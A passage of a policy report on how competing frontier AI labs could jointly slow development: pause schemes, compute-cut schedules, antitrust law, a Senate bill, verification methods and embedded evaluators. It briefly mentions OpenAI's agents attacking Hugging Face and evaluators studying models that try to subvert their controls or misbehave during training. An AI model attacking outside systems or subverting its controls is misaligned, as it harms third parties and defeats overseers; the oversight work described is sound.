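4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Other developers also improve their safeguards where necessary.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the one for pausing. Suppose a model fails if it completes 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If a score of 19 percent were enough to resume, the developer could end the pause with a trivial adjustment. Requiring a score below 5 percent and adding new tests would give it a reason to fix the underlying problem.

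They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to stop and restart the work:

| Version | Who tells the other labs | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Developers publish their results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| **Pausing agreement** | The developer whose model failed | Other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
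| **Mutual auditor** | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| **Legal requirement** | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor offers the best balance between what is desirable and what labs might accept, though they eventually want a legal requirement. Voluntary pausing is the version they like least. The versions carry different risks under competition law.

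Letting the developers decide together when to resume would create a conflict of interest. If A, B and C took a majority vote, B and C could keep A's best model on hold while they caught up. An auditor would avoid that, but labs might be reluctant to let one organisation make judgements that could cost them billions of dollars. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported in September that companies had privately discussed creating a new safety body, which could perhaps act as the auditor.

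Labs could also abuse the trigger. Alaga and Schuett warn that a lab that is behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up, and that a leader might do the same to hold back its rivals. They recommend transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers. The leader also has a reason not to test very hard, because it will often be the first to build a model that fails the tests.

How much the leader loses depends on which other models count as "similar", which Alaga and Schuett leave open. Under a narrow definition, the leader might pause alone, while a broad one would protect its position but might stop work at labs whose models were much less dangerous.

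Capabilities could also jump when large training runs resume after a pause, if researchers have kept improving their methods on small models. Some safety techniques make models more useful as well as safer. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the compute and data available for safety work during a pause, and capping any gain in capabilities.

### What has become of coordinated pausing

No group of frontier developers appears to have adopted the scheme, although in June 2026 Felstead still called it the most developed pause proposal. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its training, roughly as in step two. Under step three, its rivals would also have paused any similar models, but none announced that it had.

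The labs are closer to having a shared auditor than they were in 2023, when Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do the job. METR has since reached access agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But neither company has publicly promised to pause if METR finds something dangerous at the other.

Amodei now wants legislation to cover some of what an agreement between companies would. The principles for new laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Like Alaga and Schuett's fourth version, this approach relies on law instead of a deal between labs. But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

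### Breaches and exits

A fine may not be enough to make a lab keep its promise. Alaga and Schuett note that courts often find it hard to make a company keep an agreement, so a lab could break a pause and pay the penalty. They suggest tying penalties to revenue, or getting cloud companies to cut off computing power to a lab that breaks a pause.

The other labs could also respond by undoing their own cuts, but a lab that had raced in secret for three months would keep what it had learned. The agreement could require it to stop for at least that long while the others caught up, or to share its results with them. Sharing would remove its advantage but also spread the capabilities that the pause was meant to delay.

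An honest lab may want to leave the agreement because it needs money or thinks the danger has passed. The notice period should be long enough for the others to respond. If a lab has rented its spare chips to customers and needs three months to get them back, one month's notice leaves it unable to respond for the first two months after the other lab leaves. A longer notice period protects labs better but makes signing riskier, because a lab might have to keep holding back while an outsider overtakes it.

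*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that writers have paid little attention to how such agreements should end. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. One possible condition for lifting its restrictions is a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as intended.

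That could take longer than a deal can last. In Gan's model of two rival countries, compute keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly resumes work reaches the frozen frontier sooner and the other has less time to respond. In one example, the countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Verified, matched safety research extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but labs would face the same problem if their compute kept growing, and would need to renegotiate before they could no longer sustain the agreement.

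### One large cut or several small ones

A lab that makes its whole cut at once takes a large risk before it knows whether its rival will do the same. Suppose labs A and B instead agree to spread a one-third cut over four quarterly steps. Each takes its next step only after an auditor confirms the other's last one.

The table shows how much more compute A would need each month to keep its 1.5 to 1 advantage if B cheated, either by skipping its latest cut or by reversing all its cuts and returning to 8 units.

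| Quarter | A's monthly compute | B's promised compute | A's shortfall if B skips this cut | A's shortfall if B returns to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 11 | 7.3 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 10 | 6.7 | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 9 | 6.0 | 1 | 3 |
| **4** | 8 | 5.3 | 1 | 4 |

If B skips a cut, A can lose at most 1 unit a month for three months before it stops cooperating. That is 3 units, or about a week of A's research at full speed. If both had promised to make the whole cut at once and B had done nothing, A would have lost 12 units, or a month of research.

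These figures assume that the auditor reports at the end of each quarter. If the report on B's first skipped cut arrives a quarter late, A will already have made another cut, tripling its loss to 9 units, or about three weeks. With a single large cut, the same delay would set A back two months.

Small steps protect A less well if B reverses all its cuts at once. If B waits until the fourth quarter and then returns to 8 units, A loses a month of research, just as it would with one large cut. By then, though, A has seen B keep its word for three quarters. B may also find it hard to reverse its cuts quickly if customers are using the chips.

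The labs could start with steps that require no cuts. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that a lab publish who has the power to make its decisions and what limits it would set, which it could do without waiting for anyone else. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. This would reveal problems with the measurements before either lab gave up any research.

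The disadvantage of small steps is that they take time. Over the first year, A would give up 30 units of research under the quarterly schedule, compared with 48 if it made the whole cut immediately. If the most dangerous stage of AI development were only six months away, the quarterly schedule would by then have achieved less than two fifths of the reduction from an immediate cut. In another post, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating.

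## Would it be legal for competing AI companies to agree to slow down?

A deal between labs on cuts, an auditor and penalties would be a contract between competitors to improve their products more slowly, which US competition (antitrust) law might forbid. Customers have already sued over much less: on 18 September 2026, six days after other AI leaders endorsed Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claims that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

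### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A company cannot break Section 1 alone, so a plaintiff has to prove that at least two companies agreed on something, though not that they signed anything.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can then reply that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit. But a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

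Agreements to limit output usually belong in the same category, because customers tend to pay more when there is less to buy. As Felstead notes, the Supreme Court said this in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on the number of televised college football games.

A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Suppose three labs each plan to release a better model in March, but agree to wait until September. For six months, their customers pay the same subscription price for an older model, and no lab has to worry about losing them to a rival.

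A cap on research alone looks less like an agreement to limit output, because Larsen and Dean's version would shift compute from research to customers, who would get more AI output at first. But antitrust law also protects competition to invent better products. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce smog. The case ended in a settlement.

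### When does a pause become an agreement?

Felstead, who studies antitrust and AI at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies these rules to Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the scheme carries little legal risk because the labs haven't agreed to anything. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest version, since a court could treat it as a plain limit on output and refuse to consider the safety argument.

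A shared auditor falls in between. Each lab would sign its own contract with the auditor and promise nothing directly to its rivals. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but a failed test at one lab would still stop work at another. The federal appeals court for California and other western states made a similar distinction in a case about Las Vegas hotels. The hotels did not break Section 1 merely by licensing the same pricing software, but they would have if they had agreed among themselves to follow its recommendations. A lab that wants its rivals to show the same restraint will sign only if they do too, and a plaintiff could argue that this condition amounts to an agreement among the labs.

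Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause credible also help prove that the labs made an agreement. Labs can rely on each other only if they have made commitments, must report failed tests, can check compliance and will punish cheating. A plaintiff's lawyer would use the documents setting out these terms to show what the labs agreed and when.

The four AI leaders' statements in September were too vague to work as conditional pledges, but that may help the companies in the subscribers' lawsuit, because it makes it hard to argue that they had a deal. The subscribers also cite the employees' July statement, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But that statement asked the government to act, and the courts generally protect joint requests to government, even when competitors make them.

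A more precise pledge would carry more risk. Lab A might announce that it will cut its research compute by 30 percent from 1 March if Lab B does the same. If B publicly accepted, a court could easily see an offer and an acceptance. Even without B's acceptance, the offer might be enough to cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had said on a call with investors that Valassis would stop pursuing its only rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone. Valassis settled, so no court ruled on whether the offer was illegal.

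Labs can lawfully watch each other and respond. If lab A slows down without consulting anyone, and lab B sees this and decides to slow down too, they have both slowed down without an agreement. Either can speed up again if the other does. But they cannot discuss what counts as an equal cut or arrange joint inspections, so A might misjudge whether B is holding back or just has a delayed product.

The Justice Department has argued that competitors can break Section 1 just by sharing information, even if they don't agree on prices, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Labs that showed each other how they divide their compute, as a first step towards cutting it, would therefore need to be careful about who saw the figures and how detailed they were.

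### Is safety a defence?

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry that wanted an exception had to ask Congress for one.

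AI companies would find this hard to get around. Their main reason for wanting a joint slowdown is that competition stops each of them from slowing down alone. In court, that argument would closely resemble the engineers' claim that competition itself was dangerous.

Labs defending an agreement would first try to get a court to apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA*, even though it would ordinarily condemn limits like those on television, because teams cannot play each other without some common rules. It still found the limits illegal. Labs could argue that advanced AI needs common rules too. For example, hospitals and banks might buy more of it if every developer had to pass the same safety test. The labs would then be arguing that their agreement improves the market, which the engineers could not argue about their ban.

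Felstead also suggests that courts might be more sympathetic to AI companies because a disaster would do catastrophic harm, largely to people who had neither bought nor sold AI. A court might accept a pause that began with a failed test, applied only to similar models and ended once an independent auditor was satisfied. A general promise to cut research by a third would be much harder to defend, because its purpose is to make companies compete less.

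Some lawyers are more optimistic. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. This is compatible with Felstead's view, since most safety work does not require anyone to slow down.

Labs could hardly rely on the free-speech argument that protected vote swappers in *Porter v. Bowen*. The Supreme Court has refused to protect lawyers who jointly stopped taking cases in order to get higher fees, even though they also had a political message. Labs would have a large financial interest in their agreement too.

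### What companies can do without an exemption

Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That is true of steps a company takes alone, such as letting in outside evaluators or delaying a model. But Amodei wanted companies to discuss common limits, and he acknowledged in his essay that antitrust law might be an obstacle. He wanted the US government to mediate those discussions "or at least enable" them.

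| Conduct | Legal risk in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **One lab slows down by its own choice** | Very low | There is no agreement |
| **Labs jointly ask the government for a speed limit** | Very low | Courts protect requests to government |
| **Labs share test methods and security warnings** | Fairly low | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason |
| **Labs accept one auditor, whose findings can stop them all** | Substantial | The contracts may amount to an agreement between the labs |
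| **Labs agree to cut research or delay releases** | High | A court may treat this as a limit on output |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead's March article in Lawfare notes that they tested only models already released, possibly because the companies feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

Fear of lawsuits seems to discourage cooperation that is probably legal. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Members want to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, which means using the models' answers to train new ones. Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to stop it. They have a strong commercial interest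 in stopping distillation, so they seem unlikely to be using antitrust law as an excuse. But a company that did not want to slow down could use antitrust law as an excuse not to.

The possible damages help to explain the caution. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a court decided that an illegal slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, their losses would total $240 million and the companies would owe them $720 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government doesn't object to the slowdown.

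### Guidance and official letters

The FTC and the Justice Department could tell companies what they would and would not challenge. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 opened a joint public inquiry into replacing them. According to Just Security, they had issued no guidance on AI security as of August. Antitrust experts were still asking for some in November.

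Several of the submissions concern AI. The Mercatus Center wants the agencies to presume that genuine joint ventures in AI research help competition if they are limited to work such as research and testing. That would make it easier for labs to run safety tests together but do little for a joint pause. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the agencies to restore the old guidelines' safe harbours, which described arrangements the agencies would presume lawful but did not cover agreements that were illegal per se.

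A business review letter would be more specific. Companies describe their plan to the Justice Department, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that both often take months, but in 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests related to Covid-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. No frontier developer appears to have published a request for a letter about slowing down.

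Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance or letters from the antitrust agencies to an exemption from antitrust law. One wanted the agencies to reply promptly, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies. But one expert who wanted guidance doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition after the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers*. Neither guidance nor a letter would stop subscribers or a state from suing.

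The agencies do not seem eager to help either. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

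### Two existing laws

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies in emergencies, allows companies to make voluntary agreements with federal approval. The president must first find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work. Officials supervise the companies' meetings. The companies get a defence against antitrust claims, including those brought by private parties.

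The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would be a more unusual use, because it would hold production back. It would be easier to justify if the government thought uncontrolled AI threatened national defence. The government does not appear to have started this process for AI.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses, rather than three times that amount, for companies that notify the government. But it generally does not protect agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pause would.

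### The bill in Congress

Congress could exempt joint pauses directly. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican), would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if the agreement's only purpose is to reduce certain security risks. These include AI helping someone make a biological weapon, people losing control of AI, and AI improving itself in a way that makes such harms substantially more likely.

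The companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned limits, but would not need its approval. If anyone sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a pause likely to increase the overall danger, perhaps by letting a Chinese developer take the lead.

The bill allows only an "insubstantial part" of an action to have another purpose. MPs who pair can admit that they want an evening off, but a lab that said it had joined a pause partly to save a few billion dollars might lose the bill's protection. Such savings make matched restraint attractive to rivals, but acting for that reason could make their agreement illegal.

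Schiff and Banks proposed an earlier version on 13 July as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Its text in the Congressional Record (2026) protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, but did not expressly protect the agreement to delay. The version they introduced ten days later expressly protects that agreement. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), which tracks the House version of the separate bill, lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors and no action since its introduction.

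Schiff and Banks modelled their bill on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. A Just Security article by two people who advised the sponsors on the bill describes the 2015 law as a success because it removed doubts that official guidance had left. But a temporary extension keeps that law's protections in force only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Labs partway through a two-year agreement would be in difficulty if Congress let their exemption lapse.

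### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect labs in the European Union, where all the leading American developers have customers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine violators up to 10 percent of their worldwide annual sales.

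Article 101 also allows restrictive agreements that bring progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. Labs could argue that an agreement to make AI safer meets these conditions. A pause after a failed test would again be easier to defend than a general slowdown.

The European Commission has punished rivals for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.

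### Could an exemption shelter a cartel?

The car cases show why people distrust companies that want to limit competition in research. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". One contributor to the Chamber of Commerce's panel warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition.

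Leading AI companies could gain from a joint slowdown even if it made nobody safer, just as both rivals in the earlier contest over 100 gained by holding back. The companies could also write safety tests that a small rival could not afford to run, and they could use their meetings to discuss prices. In March, White House official Ryan Baasch called it a "blessing" that at least five frontier labs kept overtaking each other, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). An agreement to slow down could end much of that competition.

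Making companies prove their purpose gives some protection, but purpose is hard to judge when the same agreement would increase both safety and profits. The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret, so customers might not know that a pause existed, and it sets no time limit on a pause. Its exemption for sharing information explicitly does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but the bill does not repeat this limit for agreements to delay AI. A court would probably reject a price-fixing deal anyway, since fixing prices does not make AI safer. A delay that happened to keep a newcomer out of the market would be harder to judge.

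Congress could reduce the danger by publishing the notices, letting smaller developers join on equal terms and ending each pause after a few months unless an independent body renewed it. It could also require labs to use the compute they saved for safety research or to serve customers. A company that still wanted the pause under these conditions would be more believable.

### A rule made by government

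The companies would not need an exemption if the law required them to slow down. Felstead argues that a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also bind a lab that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Companies can ask for it together, and even the subscribers who sued do not object, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

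Official encouragement does not exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known of and accepted their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. For the same reason, labs could not defend a joint slowdown by citing the president's signature on the White House Accord. The accord also does not mention a slowdown.

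Congress has not passed a speed limit for AI. Companies could try to shape one in their own favour, as David Sacks suspects. But legislators would have to debate it in public, and they could hear from customers and smaller rivals before deciding how much companies must slow down.

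## Could each company tell whether the others had slowed down?

Whether companies slowed down by law or by agreement, someone would have to check that they had. Checking is easy in a legislature. When Brandon Lewis broke his pair in July 2018, the other side could find out within minutes. But a company would break a deal inside its own data centres, so its rivals might not notice until it released a surprisingly good model.

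### What outsiders can see

Rivals can find out a fair amount about a company's equipment. Large data centres show up in satellite images, and the power they draw gives a rough idea of how many chips they hold. Chipmakers know how many chips each customer has bought. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a company's chips are serving customers, testing a safety method or training the next model. If a lab moved a third of its chips from research to serving customers, its data centres would look much the same from the outside. Outsiders also cannot see better algorithms, which let a company do more with the same chips, or how much a company uses models it has not released.

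Public releases are a poor guide to how fast a company is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from one jump. The models Anthropic was using internally showed that progress had sped up.

A company's own statements can also mislead, even when they are true, by leaving out details a rival would want when deciding whether to keep its side of a deal. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. There, the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It considered this more likely too high than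 too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The evaluator METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

### What the main methods can establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an inspector must check that a company's reports about its computing are both true and complete. A lab could keep perfect records of half its work and still fail the check for completeness.

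Counting chips helps with the second. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips at one site, enough for 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it reports using 45 million to serve customers and 20 million for research, it has 7 million left to explain. Some chips may have been idle or broken, so the gap alone doesn't prove a violation, but it limits how much the lab could be hiding there. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) keeps this manageable by setting a compute threshold below which a violation is not possible, so that inspectors can concentrate on the compute above it.

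Inspectors can also visit sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, because it needs no new technology. But it takes a lot of labour, and inspectors can't see what happens between visits.

Sensors could monitor the chips the rest of the time. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used measurements taken outside a chip to track the electric current flowing into it. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods in which the chip was doing prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run, though, would set off many sensors at once.

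The sensor's main limitation is that it can only distinguish training a model from running one. An AI agent doing research is a model being run, so its work could look much like a customer's use of the model.

A third party could also check the records of a training run by repeating parts of it and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues think this would probably need separate computers that both sides trust, and that it poses unsolved technical problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that inspectors could compare it with the company's records. Neither method would find a data centre the company had not declared.

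People can explain what a computing job was for, which can't be determined from the hardware alone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check whether developers are obeying limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and Scher warns that others may prove undesirable.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Readiness |
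|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip counts and site inspections** | How much compute a company has at known sites | What the compute is for | Inspections are possible now but need many staff |
| **Sensors and traffic recorders** | Whether activity matches the company's records | Whether permitted-looking work is capability research | Needs more research and testing |
| **Repeating parts of a training run** | Whether the run happened as reported | Runs the company did not report | Unsolved technical problems |
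| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | What work was for and who ordered it | Anything witnesses do not know or will not reveal | Available now, but reliability is unclear |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified, but they expected that the technical methods could still be defeated until researchers made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verification systems take a long time to test and install, and that there may not be enough time if work begins only after a catastrophe. Companies that wanted to start slowing down in early 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors and witnesses.

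That may be less of a handicap for companies than for countries. Baker and colleagues sought checks that would work against a government determined to hide something. An American company cannot stop its staff from resigning or a court from demanding its documents. More than 1,300 people signed the employees' statement on pacing in July, so a lab that secretly broke a deal might need people who had publicly worried about speed to keep quiet. This protection will weaken as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer people will need to know what the lab is doing.

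### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei's September plan would give embedded evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started with a team of six from METR.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees can use Anthropic's internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of Anthropic's models among these categories. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

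OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower job:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
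- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The terms of Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are the most detailed, and they differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Selected models, tests and documents |
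| **Redactions** | Anthropic can require them in set categories | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
| **Unreleased models** | No general ban on publishing results | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| **What the evaluator can disclose** | Whether it thinks redactions were justified | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

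Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a security flaw, but a similar delay in reporting a breach would give a company that was cheating more time before its rivals found out.

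In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said OpenAI had fallen well short of Sam Altman's promise to give assessors employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not already approved, and it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

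Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this term and notes that Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm. Under such a rule, an employee's tip about a secret project might not reach rivals for some time.

Even so, evaluators have more freedom than they did a year earlier. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications.

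### Does anyone check the pace?

None of the four assessments at OpenAI covers how fast the company is improving its models. OpenAI has published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, but the assessors have not announced that they will check those figures.

METR has measured how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Its study began in August, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of one person's work to answer one set of questions at one company. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training compute, headcount and test scores.

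METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The statistical margin of error ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic had promised to slow by a third, to about 1.3, some of METR's alternative calculations would be consistent with either speed. An agreement that limited compute would be easier to check than one that limited progress, because an auditor could count the compute used instead of estimating how fast the models were improving.

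Slow detection is also a problem because it makes cheating worthwhile. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. If that threshold had been the trigger for a joint pause, other labs would have waited nearly four months to learn that Anthropic might have reached it.

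METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, in which each company shared information on trends in its pace of progress. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. A deal between rivals would need those comparisons, and an auditor free to make them even if a company objected.

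Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Government support might make evaluators less dependent on the goodwill of the companies they inspect.

### Matching disclosure and matching cuts

Anthropic let evaluators in without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI followed. This is a weaker precedent for a joint slowdown than it looks, because rivals can match disclosure much more easily than a cut in AI development. Anthropic loses little if the evaluator METR works in its offices while OpenAI has no equivalent, and it may gain trust by going first.

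OpenAI announced its agreements nine weeks after Altman's promise, and they gave assessors less access than he had described. If Anthropic had cut its research and OpenAI had been as slow to match the cut, Anthropic would have been at a disadvantage in the meantime. In the earlier example, Lab A cut its research from 12 units of compute a month to 8. If Lab B had taken nine weeks to respond, A would have given up more than 8 units, or about three weeks of research at full speed. If B had then cut by less than it had promised, A would have kept losing ground to B.

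OpenAI may not have been responding mainly to Anthropic, either. The White House Accord required both companies to work with outside auditors. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Disclosure could still help make a cut possible. Once METR knows how a lab records its compute and whom to ask, it could check compliance with a limit much sooner than an auditor new to the lab.

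### The cost of openness

A company that opens its records risks helping its rivals. Anthropic describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, but an agreement on research compute would depend on it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. For this study, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. It said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may have been convenient for Anthropic, but the concern is reasonable, because a company that revealed a better way to train models in order to prove it was slowing down could speed up everyone else.

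A lab could get round this by showing its evidence to an evaluator, who would give rivals only the conclusion. The evaluator could report, for example, that the lab had kept within a 15 percent cap on research without revealing what the research was. Rivals would also avoid exchanging detailed figures that might cause trouble under competition law. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk despite the redactions.

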